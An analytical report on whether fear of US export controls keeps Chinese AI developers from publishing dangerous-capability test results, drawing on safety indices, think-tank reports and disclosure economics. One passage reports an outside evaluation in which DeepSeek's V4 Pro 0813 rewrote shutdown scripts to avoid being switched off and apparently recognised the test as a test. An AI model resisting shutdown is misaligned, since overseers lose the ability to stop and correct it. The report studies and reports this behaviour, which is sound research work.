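# Does US export-control scrutiny keep Chinese AI developers silent about dangerous capabilities?

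## The silence to be explained and the hypothesis about it

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. Until Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, these companies published very little about whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or act harmfully without human direction. The leading American developers publish long reports on these abilities when they launch a model.

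One proposed explanation for the difference is US export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and a Chinese developer that announced a dangerous model would give Americans who want tighter restrictions an argument for them. Other possible explanations are that the developers never ran the tests, or that they spent their effort on the content rules that Chinese regulators enforce. Companies rarely explain why they leave something out, so any claim about their motives is an inference from what they published and when.

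### The developers and the restrictions

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up, became famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1, whose success so alarmed investors that the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models, which in September 2025 overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly named Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models, and MiniMax is a start-up of the same generation. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) counted 22 open models from five Chinese laboratories that ranked above the best American open model on a popular leaderboard in December 2025. Those five laboratories included the delivery company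 Meituan but not MiniMax.

These companies release many of their models with open weights. The weights are the parameters that determine a model's output, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model on their own machines, beyond the developer's control. Safeguards, the trained refusals and filters meant to prevent harmful use, often fail under these conditions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, warned in its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. An open model's underlying abilities therefore matter more than its refusals, and a foreign government can measure those abilities without asking the developer.

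Export controls are government rules that ban sending goods, software or technology abroad, or require a licence for it. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment and the most powerful chips for training language models, and Japan and the Netherlands soon imposed similar limits on equipment. *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025), which covers the effects up to July 2025, concluded that Chinese companies still trained models roughly as good as American ones but may have struggled to serve them to users at scale. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its programming interface after releasing R1, presumably for lack of chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." His remark is good evidence that a Chinese developer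 has something to lose from harsher controls, but it was not about safety reports and has no bearing on them.

The chip controls apply to a whole country, whereas the Entity List names particular foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, which the Commerce Department usually refuses. If a company's report on a dangerous model led to tighter chip controls, every Chinese developer would be harmed, including those that had published nothing, while an Entity List entry would harm only the company that wrote the report. A company weighing only its own interests should therefore worry more about the list.

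### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous capability is a model's ability to give serious help with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously in harmful ways. Developers measure it with dangerous-capability evaluations, often using a version of the model without trained refusals so that testers do not mistake unwillingness to answer for inability. Testers give the model tasks that represent steps in a real attack, let it use tools such as a command line, and compare its scores with those of human experts or earlier models. The developer then checks the results against a threshold and decides which safeguards the model needs before release.

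The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven outside experts grades AI companies, documents many such tests. In biology, OpenAI asked its GPT-5.5 questions about 52 laboratory protocols, on which an expert at the 80th percentile scores 36.4%. In cybersecurity, several developers use CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 tasks that require a model to reproduce vulnerabilities in real software. Autonomy tests usually assess whether a model could do AI research unaided, and one of OpenAI's has the model debug 41 real bugs from the company's past experiments.

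Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests is different from testing whether it has dangerous capabilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison, but that result doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 knows enough biology to help an attacker. In this report, a developer is silent about dangerous capabilities if it has published no results from testing for them, whatever the reason, even if it has published refusal rates.

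### What the developers published in 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology, records what each company disclosed about its flagship model, field by field. Its late 2025 sheet, *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), covers DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The July 2026 edition of the index covers DeepSeek's V4, GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5 Max, with evidence up to 3 June 2026.

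| Field and date | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, late 2025 | Nothing | Final safety tests ran on the released version; no details | Nothing |
| Biological and chemical, mid-2026 | Nothing | Final safety tests ran on the released version; no details | Nothing |
| Cyber, late 2025 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cyber, mid-2026 | Nothing | 43.2% on CyberGym, presented as a measure of performance | Nothing |
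| Autonomous AI research, late 2025 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Autonomous AI research, mid-2026 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

In July 2026 the panel gave all three companies an F for risk assessment, the part of the index that includes these tests. That grade is less specific than the table because it also covers matters such as outside testing and bounties for people who report flaws. Since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), DeepSeek's overall grade had fallen from D to F and Z.ai's from D to D-, while Alibaba's had stayed at D-.

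The French company Mistral also received an F for risk assessment, and its entries are blank in all three fields. Elon Musk's xAI published nothing on autonomous AI research in either edition. Mistral is not under a US chip embargo, so its blank entries show that a developer can publish nothing about dangerous capabilities without fearing the US government. They do not explain why DeepSeek's entries are blank.

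The index leaves out Moonshot and MiniMax. A broader review by the research firm SemiAnalysis covers both, along with DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and four other Chinese companies. It examined 857 models that the nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the reviewers found a published safety result they could match to a specific model for 31 releases, or 3.6%. Only nine releases had one at or before launch, and 813 had no safety disclosure that the reviewers could find.

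These figures cover safety tests of every kind, so the share of releases with a dangerous-capability result is probably well below 3.6%. But the count goes back to 2021, when hardly any developer anywhere ran such evaluations, and it gives a forgotten early model the same weight as a flagship. It is good evidence that Chinese developers seldom report on safety, but weaker evidence about their best recent models, for which the institute's table is the better guide.

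Public pledges had not ended the silence. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies from several countries, including China, promised to develop frameworks for evaluating and managing severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had done so, though compliance was patchy elsewhere too. DeepSeek was also missing from the second round of a set of domestic Chinese safety commitments. The same article describes an exception, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which published the results of its own frontier-risk evaluations in 2025. The lab works under the same American chip controls as the companies, so the controls alone do not make publication impossible. But the comparison is imperfect, because the lab does not depend on selling models as a start-up does.

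Most of what outsiders know about Chinese models in each field comes from people who did not build them. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that researches AI safety and advises companies on it, runs a monitoring platform that tests models from 15 leading developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. It set up the platform partly because developers' own assessments "lack standardization and independent verification," according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In August 2026 its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The hypothesis about export controls depends on what the developers themselves knew and when, which these results do not show.

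### No test, a withheld test, or only good news

A blank entry in the institute's table is compatible with three quite different situations.

The developer may be silent because it ran no test. The Future of Life Institute concedes that companies control what they disclose, which makes poor transparency hard to tell from poor practice, and Reuters' account of the SemiAnalysis count also allows for private testing. Some testimony supports neglect. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes Chinese laboratories as generally treating safety as a compliance obligation, and several people its researchers spoke to argued that American limits on computing power leave less computing power for testing. If those people are right, export controls could produce silence without any fear of publicity, because a laboratory short of chips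 skips the evaluation. That is not the effect the hypothesis describes, so evidence for the shortage should not count as evidence for the fear.

Alternatively, the developer may have run the test and not published the result. Z.ai comes closest to a documented instance. According to the institute's sheets, the company ran its final safety evaluations on the same versions of GLM-4.6 and GLM-5 that it released, but the sheets give no details. It is unclear whether the tests measured dangerous capabilities or only refusals and forbidden content, and Z.ai had published no safety framework that would settle the matter. In another instance, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute affiliated with the Chinese state, found high risks when it tested Chinese models but left the developers' names off most of the results, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches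 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains. CAICT therefore knows which models did badly, but it is unclear whom it meant to protect by omitting the names, or from which readers.

The remaining possibility is that the developer published only favourable results, but whether a result is favourable depends on the reader. Z.ai's technical paper on GLM-5 reports that the model scored 43.2% on CyberGym. Skill at finding software vulnerabilities is a selling point to customers but could be a warning to American officials. A company worried mainly about those officials would probably have left the number out, unless it judged that a middling score would alarm nobody.

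A more recent case is harder to classify. DeepSeek commissioned an outside evaluation of its V4 Pro 0813 model, and Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) came out on 26 November. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance whatever the outcome, and gave DeepSeek no power to revise or veto the findings. Its main conclusions, field by field, were these:

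- In cyber offence, the model can help users find and exploit vulnerabilities, but it cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- In biology, it beats human baselines on selected benchmarks and may lower the knowledge needed for some dual-use work, such as troubleshooting laboratory experiments.
- In chemistry, it has substantial knowledge but trails the strongest models in the comparison.
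- On loss of control, it has limited ability to copy or improve itself. In tests without extra guardrails, however, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being switched off, against 12% with guardrails.

Concordia AI warned that the model often showed signs of recognising the shutdown test as a test, so the 40% figure should be read with caution. Attempts to break the safeguards cut the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points on a 100-point scale.

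Some of these findings are unflattering, and DeepSeek could not have stopped their publication. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese developers allow only flattering results to appear. But overall, the model's dangerous capabilities fell short of those of the best open and closed models in every field tested, and a company that expects that result risks little by paying for the assessment. The evidence against selective publication would be stronger if DeepSeek had commissioned the assessment for a frontier model. The evaluators also used only the model's public interface, so their report doesn't show whether DeepSeek holds results of its own. Still, the mood had changed by December, when Thorbecke (2026) argued in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

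### The hypothesis, link by link

The claim that export-control scrutiny keeps Chinese developers silent sounds like a single idea, but it needs four things to be true.

1. Knowledge: the developer knows that its model has a dangerous capability.
2. Notice: Americans who favour tighter controls would notice a published result.
3. Harm: their use of the result would make restrictions on the developer, or on China, likelier or harsher.
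4. Avoidance: by staying silent, the developer avoids that harm.

The hypothesis fails if any one of the four conditions is false. A developer that has run no tests has no results to hide. If nobody in Washington reads model reports, or if restrictions follow from other considerations, publishing does not make restrictions more likely. If the Americans will learn of the capability anyway, silence does not help the developer. Even if each condition is likely to hold, all four together may not be. If, purely for illustration, each has an 80% chance of holding given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

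A company acts on its expectations, so the links of notice, harm and avoidance need only seem likely to its managers. They could be wrong about Washington and still stay silent. But Chinese companies can also see the record of what American officials and advocates do, and a fear that this record keeps contradicting becomes a less plausible motive each year. Evidence about American behaviour therefore bears on the hypothesis, even though the hypothesis concerns decisions made in Beijing and Hangzhou.

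The easiest part of the hypothesis to accept is that American analysts are paying attention to Chinese AI. In June 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Red Lines*, which calls advanced Chinese AI "a serious and growing threat" to national security and counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. The report's timing is awkward for the idea that developers stay silent to avoid scrutiny, because as of 3 June the Future of Life Institute had found no dangerous-capability results from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Their silence had not kept American analysts from describing Chinese models as dangerous, though it may have kept them from quoting the companies' own numbers.

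The hypothesis explains some blank entries better than others. It fits well if the developer ran a test and withheld the results. If the developer ran no test, it lacked the knowledge that the hypothesis requires. It may still have suspected a dangerous capability and avoided testing so as to have nothing to report, but this is nearly impossible to prove, because a company that skips a test out of caution looks the same from outside as one that skips it out of indifference. If the developer published only some of its results, the hypothesis fits only if the missing ones are the alarming ones.

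With this last condition, the hypothesis predicts that a developer afraid of American readers will withhold its worst results and publish reassuring ones. In mid-2026, autonomous AI research was a safe subject for almost everyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported that their flagship models fell below the companies' own thresholds for it. A Chinese developer could have reported the same at little risk, and might even have gained some goodwill. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published nothing on this subject either, which looks more like neglect than fear.

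## The case that American scrutiny keeps developers silent

No analyst, company employee or Chinese commentator appears to have argued in public that Chinese developers hide dangerous capabilities for fear of American export controls. The hypothesis is an inference from incentives, though people have made similar arguments, mostly about chips and American motives.

The closest evidence concerns hardware. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published after the release of R1, argues that a Chinese laboratory with banned chips has a reason to conceal them, since admitting to them would be a confession. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an unnamed senior American official claimed DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's most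 advanced chip, the Blackwell, and would probably remove the technical signs of it. The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* adds that DeepSeek planned to credit Huawei's chips in public. Even if the official was right, this applies only partly to dangerous capabilities. Using banned chips may break American rules, while training a model that is good at hacking does not, so a developer has more reason to hide its chips than its model's hacking scores.

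Chinese commentators have voiced another part of the hypothesis, the belief that Americans collect security findings to justify restrictions. In September 2026 the Chinese business site Huxiu published a partial translation of *Red Lines*, a report on Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The translation, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), has a headline saying that American hawks admit to losing on two fronts. The editors' introduction told readers that the report's "security threats" ultimately served to lobby the American state to suppress China. The translation also made one of the report's claims stronger. CNAS had called Chinese systems "increasingly useful for relevant tasks" in biology, but the Chinese text has it judging that they might match America's in biological weapons. A manager who read only that version could easily conclude that any biology score was politically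 dangerous. An official Chinese answer translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly complains that Washington uses "baseless excuses" to sanction Chinese companies.

An executive who believes all this has reason to keep a dangerous result private, but none has said that this is why they did so. The one reported case of a withheld evaluation is DeepSeek's. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* (Chang and Hsiao, September 2025) relays a South China Morning Post story, based on unnamed sources, that the company completed an evaluation of frontier risks and published none of it. If the story is right, at least one developer had results to withhold. But the experts in the article attribute the secrecy to Beijing's wariness about AI and to the fear of losing the confidence of Chinese regulators and investors,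 and export controls do not come up.

### The developer's calculation

Suppose that a developer has tested its model and found a dangerous capability. Publishing the result would bring some benefit, B, in sales, investment or reputation, after subtracting the cost of preparing the report. It might also raise the chance that Washington restricts the company. Call the rise in that chance Δp, and the loss from a restriction L. A developer that cares only about money should publish only if

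B > Δp × L

Δp is the change in the probability of restriction that publishing causes. A company that expects a 30% chance of restriction whether or not it publishes has a Δp of zero, so the threat of restriction gives it no reason to stay silent, however large the loss would be.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Publication raises the chance of restriction by 2 percentage points, from 10% to 12%, and a restriction would cost the company $1 billion. The expected cost of publishing is 0.02 × $1 billion, or $20 million, so the company should publish only if the report is worth more than $20 million to it. Changing either number changes the answer in proportion:

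| Rise in the chance of restriction | Loss of $100 million | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $0.1 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| 2 points | $2 million | $20 million | $200 million |
| 10 points | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

The values in the table's top-left and bottom-right cells differ by a factor of ten thousand. A little good publicity would justify the report in the first case, while hardly any report would be worth the risk in the second. Nobody outside the companies knows which cell matches their managers' estimates, so the inequality alone cannot show that fear of Washington is enough to silence them.

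It also treats a 2% chance of losing $1 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $20 million. A start-up worth about $1 billion might give up far more than $20 million to avoid that risk, because losing $1 billion would ruin it. Alibaba could absorb that loss. It plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified in April to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The hypothesis should therefore fit DeepSeek and Moonshot better than Alibaba.

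The size of L depends on how a company gets its computing power. Late in 2025 Washington loosened its controls on AI chips. In testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Lohn (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary had just told the Senate that China had bought none of the newly available chips. Beijing apparently preferred to build up its own chip industry, even if that meant shortages. Chinese-made chips took 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, Chan told the Select Committee, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90% or more before 2023. A company can't lose a legal supply that it isn't using. Still, Chan lists smuggled chips and rented computing power abroad among the things that have kept Chinese laboratories close behind American ones, and a company that relies on either could lose a lot if Washington singled it out.

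Chinese developers could also lose American customers. In July 2026 Chinese models accounted for about 60% of the text that US companies processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many different models, according to CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts*. That share probably overstates the developers' revenue, because anyone may host an open-weight model without buying access from its developer. The Entity List alone would not take these customers away, since it restricts exports to a company and not purchases from it, but Washington has other instruments that could. An article on the national security site Just Security about distillation, which is training a model on a stronger one's outputs, lists a new sanctions order, a Treasury list of Chinese military-industrial companies and a similar Pentagon list alongside the Entity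 List.

American scrutiny explains a company's silence only if the company would otherwise have published. In the inequality, B must be above zero but below Δp × L. In the example above, a developer would withhold a report worth $5 million to it because of the $20 million risk, but it would not publish a report worth nothing to it even if there were no export controls. So the hypothesis depends on what a Chinese developer could gain from publishing as well as on what it could lose.

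### Why the same report is worth more in America

American developers benefit from publishing alarming results. Sarah Sun, who directs the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, told Chang and Hsiao that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk assessments to support fundraising and transparency. Corporate customers can also use the reports to vet suppliers. The US government is interested in these risks too. *The Batch*'s *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes a new multi-agency task force, announced by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, that will test cutting-edge models for national security risks before their public release. Because the government will soon have its own results, a developer reveals little to officials by publishing, and it gains a reputation for cooperating.

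A Chinese developer has a much smaller audience for such a report at home. The government reviews Chinese models for safety and content before release, but in July 2026 a contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* wrote that the government did not seem to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities. A developer that reports on those capabilities is therefore offering information the regulator hasn't requested. The same contributor noted that developers keep in regular informal contact with regulators, so a company that found something alarming could tell the officials who matter to it without telling anyone in Washington.

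To use invented numbers again, an American developer might gain $30 million from publishing a report that raises its chance of a $1 billion loss by half a percentage point, an expected cost of $5 million. A Chinese developer with the same result might gain $2 million at an expected cost of $20 million. The American developer would then publish and the Chinese developer wouldn't, even if they were equally honest.

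American developers are in a less comfortable position than the numbers suggest. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's latest models because of their hacking abilities, though it has since lifted the controls, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). Not all American companies disclose novel risks in detail, either. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty companies and found that 60% of the American ones and none of the Chinese ones did so. The review covers harms and misuse in general as well as dangerous capabilities.

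### From a capability finding to a request for policy

How much publishing a result raises a developer's risk depends on what Americans would do with it. *Red Lines*, a CNAS paper by Daniel Remler, uses results already available to argue that Washington should judge Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones. Remler, who used to lead AI policy in a State Department office, reasons that a model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American model does it better. By that standard, a Chinese developer can't reassure Washington by publishing a score below OpenAI's.

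CNAS assessed cyberattack capabilities mainly with Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking exercises. It concluded that DeepSeek-R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking could handle common, straightforward security tests but needed human guidance for complex, multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete some tasks alone that a mid-level human operator might perform. CNAS expected Chinese models to reach that level during 2026, and warned that American defenders could not monitor or cut off a model running on an attacker's own machines.

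The main figure on biology is DeepSeek-R1's score of 38.6% on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, against a human average of 22.6%. CNAS took this to mean that the model could troubleshoot laboratory procedures and reason about pathogens better than trained virologists. It also conceded that the link between such abilities and actual misuse remains unclear. That caution is fair, because answering questions about laboratory work is very different from doing it.

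None of these scores for Chinese models came from their developers. The researchers who built the virology test ran R1 on it. The Cybench scores for Chinese models came from Concordia AI's monitoring platform, CAISI and an academic evaluation of Kimi K2.5, while some of the American scores in the same chart came from Anthropic's and xAI's own reports. Concordia's platform also supplied the most embarrassing figures on safeguards. Across successive models, the refusal rate for harmful biology questions fell from 98% to 6% at Tencent and from 96% to 7% at ByteDance.

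The companies' silence left the Cybench chart in *Red Lines* without data for DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Qwen 3.5 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0, the newest models it names. This is the paper's best evidence that a developer gains something from silence, if only time. But in its biology chapter, *Red Lines* criticizes the silence itself, noting that no Chinese technical paper mentions testing for biological risks and citing Z.ai's and Moonshot's own pages as evidence.

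CNAS did use the developers' numbers for ordinary performance. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2.5 scored 50.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of software work through a command line, and Z.ai reported 56.2% for GLM-5, slightly ahead of GPT-5.2's 54%. The companies published those scores to attract customers, but CNAS presented them as a sign that Chinese models were already useful to the Chinese military. In a passage about Chinese developers automating their research, it also quoted MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model handled 30 to 50% of its own development workflow. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie conceded in early 2026 that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening," and CNAS cited this as evidence that export controls were working.

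This helps the hypothesis explain an awkward fact, that Chinese developers don't publish even harmless-looking scores on autonomous AI research. If American analysts can use a low score as well as a high one, a nervous company might reasonably publish neither. But such a company should also have withheld its coding scores, and Chinese developers advertise those at every launch. The inequality can account for this if coding scores sell models and are therefore worth the risk. In that case, though, the difference between what developers publish and what they withhold lies mostly in B, the benefit, and fear of Washington explains less of it.

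Having described the threat, CNAS made six recommendations:

1. The Commerce Department should publish a national security assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release.
2. The government's cybersecurity agency should issue alerts about Chinese models and set up a centre where American companies can share intelligence on threats.
3. Commerce should write security-testing guidelines for American companies that host models from foreign adversaries.
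4. The Energy Department should run a classified programme of adversarial tests on Chinese models.
5. The State Department should hold monthly meetings with a core group of allies.
6. Commerce should report twice a year on China's AI industry, to inform export controls, investment screening and other restrictions.

None of the six recommendations would restrict chips. But CNAS wrote that the threats also demand more aggressive tools, including tighter export controls and investment restrictions, and that the government needs better analysis before it can calibrate them. The recommendations would build the evidence for such restrictions. Publishing a result might therefore harm a company, because the result could become part of that evidence.

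The 72-hour rule would also make silence much less useful, because a developer that hid a dangerous capability would gain about three days if the testing were thorough. By June 2026 Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after finishing the analysis. CNAS wanted the deadline to cover new model families and significant upgrades from at least seven named developers, with classified findings ready for officials within 96 hours. It proposed $10 million to $20 million a year for the work.

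Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, drew policy proposals within weeks. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* set out an American policy for Chinese models, prompted by K3's coding ability, low price, open weights and lack of guardrails. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposed that any model, Chinese or American, should reach the US market only after passing tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Anthropic, a commercial rival of Moonshot, has also called on policymakers to tighten Chinese laboratories' access to computing power so that democracies keep a commanding lead. Many people clearly have reasons to use a damaging result, but in these cases they made their proposals without one from the developer.

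In one case, a developer's own paper served as evidence against it in Congress. Testifying in April 2026 at a Select Committee hearing on Chinese theft of American AI, Mahmood (2026) cited DeepSeek's paper on R1, in which the company described using external data to improve the model. The paper concerned training methods, not dangerous capabilities, but a cautious lawyer at a Chinese company could conclude that disclosing either is risky.

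### Which developers should be quietest

The inequality predicts which developers should be most silent, and observers can test this without knowing what executives were thinking. The Commerce Department cannot add a company to the Entity List twice, so the Δp for listing is zero for a company already on it. L is small for a company that uses no American chips and has no American customers. Silence should therefore be greatest among developers that Washington has not yet restricted and that depend on American chips or customers, and least among developers already on the Entity List.

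Z.ai has been on the US Entity List since January 2025. An interagency committee reportedly recommended adding DeepSeek, but the White House held back to avoid escalating tensions with China, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List*. CTV News reported that in July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of possible sanctions after officials accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from an Anthropic model. It also reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether companies like Moonshot had illegal access to American chips. If fear of Washington explains the silence, DeepSeek and Moonshot should be quieter than Z.ai, which is already listed.

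Up to the summer of 2026, Z.ai was slightly more open than the other companies, as the only one with any entries in the Future of Life Institute's table. In June, ChinaTalk recounts, Z.ai's Tang Jie told Elon Musk on X that by the end of the year China would have a model on a par with Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed the White House. Z.ai was also the first to publish, with GLM-5.3 in August.

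The timing fits less well, because in late 2025, after most of a year on the Entity List, Z.ai had still published nothing on cyberattacks or autonomous research. It may have stayed silent because it still had something to lose. CNAS notes that Cursor and Windsurf, coding tools popular in Silicon Valley, had built Z.ai's models into their products, and sanctions could cut off that business.

Z.ai also differs from DeepSeek and Moonshot in ways unrelated to export controls. It earns much of its revenue from Chinese state-owned companies, has close ties to the government, and is listed in Hong Kong, and any of these might give it a reason to publish. MiniMax is also listed in Hong Kong but was not on the Entity List as of June 2026. If investors were pushing Z.ai to disclose, they should have pushed MiniMax as well.

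Only one of these leading developers is on the list, so any comparison rests on very few cases, and a single disclosure by an exposed company counts heavily against the prediction. Moonshot made such a disclosure in October 2026, three months after Bessent's warning.

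## The case that scrutiny rewards disclosure

Publishing a dangerous result might lower a developer's chance of restriction, although the inequality B > Δp × L assumes the opposite. Suppose American officials already believe that a model can run a whole cyberattack by itself, and the developer's tests show that it can only help a skilled person find bugs. If publishing the tests reassured the officials, Δp would be negative, and the developer should publish even if the report brought in no customers. On this view, suspicion gives a developer a reason to publish, because readers who distrust it will otherwise assume that its model is more dangerous than it is.

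Around 1980, economists studying sellers who know more than their customers concluded that, under certain conditions, every seller discloses what it knows, including sellers with bad news.

### Why silence unravels

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a monopolist selling boxes containing 0 to 100 apples. The buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. The seller may say nothing, or something vague, but cannot lie, because the buyers can count the apples later. If the seller says nothing, a buyer reasons that a seller with three apples would have said "at least three", so the box is probably empty. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number. This result held even though Grossman's seller had no competitors or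 repeat customers, and so had the most temptation to mislead.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for any interested party that supplies data to a decision-maker. One of his examples is a firm dealing with its regulator, which is closer to the position of an AI company facing the US Commerce Department. The firm can withhold data but can't falsify them. The regulator responds with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", assuming that any withheld information is very unfavourable, so the firm's best reply is to disclose everything.

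The same reasoning works for dangerous AI models. Suppose each model has a danger level between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as dangerous as any), with every level equally likely, and that every developer has tested its model and readers know this. If only developers with models below 0.5 publish, readers will assume the silent ones are at 0.75, the average of the rest. A developer with a model at 0.6 then gains by publishing, because its model is safer than readers assume, and so does every other developer up to 0.75. Readers now put the remaining silent developers at 0.875, so developers up to that level publish too. This continues until nobody gains from silence. Economists call this process unravelling, and it happens because the safest of the silent developers' models is always safer than their average.

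Grossman's argument depends on claims being truthful and easy to check. He contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's boast that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". A developer's statement that its model is safe resembles the doctor's boast. A score on a public benchmark such as CyberGym is more like the diamond's weight, particularly for an open-weight model, because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test.

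The argument also requires readers to know that the firm has the information. Milgrom acknowledged that his buyer could, in effect, verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Officials in Washington cannot verify that for a Chinese developer, and they cannot tell from a blank entry whether DeepSeek has run a biology test.

### When the developer may not have tested

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about information that would move their company's share price but not its future earnings. One answer economists took from his paper is that investors don't know whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this answer in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

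To apply this to AI, let p be the probability that a developer has tested its model (unrelated to Δp). Danger is again uniform from 0 to 1, and the developer wants readers to believe its model's danger is as low as possible. A developer that has not tested has no result to publish and can't prove that it has none. One that has tested can publish the true result or stay silent. Readers know p but not which developers have tested.

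1. Readers can't tell silent developers apart, so they give all of them the same estimated danger, t. A developer that has tested publishes if its true danger is below t, because it then looks safer than a silent developer, and otherwise stays silent.
2. The silent developers are of two kinds. Those that never tested are a share 1 − p of all developers, and their average danger is ½. Those that tested and found a danger above t are a share p(1 − t), and their average danger is (1 + t)/2.
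3. If readers reason correctly, t equals the average danger of everyone who is silent:

   t = [(1 − p) × ½ + p(1 − t) × (1 + t)/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p(1 − t)]

4. Multiplying this out gives pt² − 2t + 1 = 0. One solution is greater than 1, which is impossible here, and the other is

   t = (1 − √(1 − p))/p

If p is 0.5, √(1 − p) is 0.707, so t = 0.293/0.5 = 0.586. If p is 0.9, the square root is 0.316 and t = 0.684/0.9 = 0.760.

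| Chance that a developer has tested (p) | Danger that readers assume if it is silent (t) | Tested developers that hide their result | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.513 | 49% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.586 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.760 | 24% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.909 | 9% | 90% |

Suppose a developer has tested its model and found a danger of 0.7. If readers think that half of developers test (p = 0.5), they assign a silent developer a danger of t = 0.586, so this developer looks safer if it says nothing. If readers think that nine in ten test, t rises to 0.760, and the developer should publish. The model and officials' attitudes to danger are the same in both cases. Silence helps only while outsiders doubt that the developer ran the tests. As p approaches 1, so does t, and Grossman's and Milgrom's result holds again.

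In a later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye similarly showed that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firms have received information.

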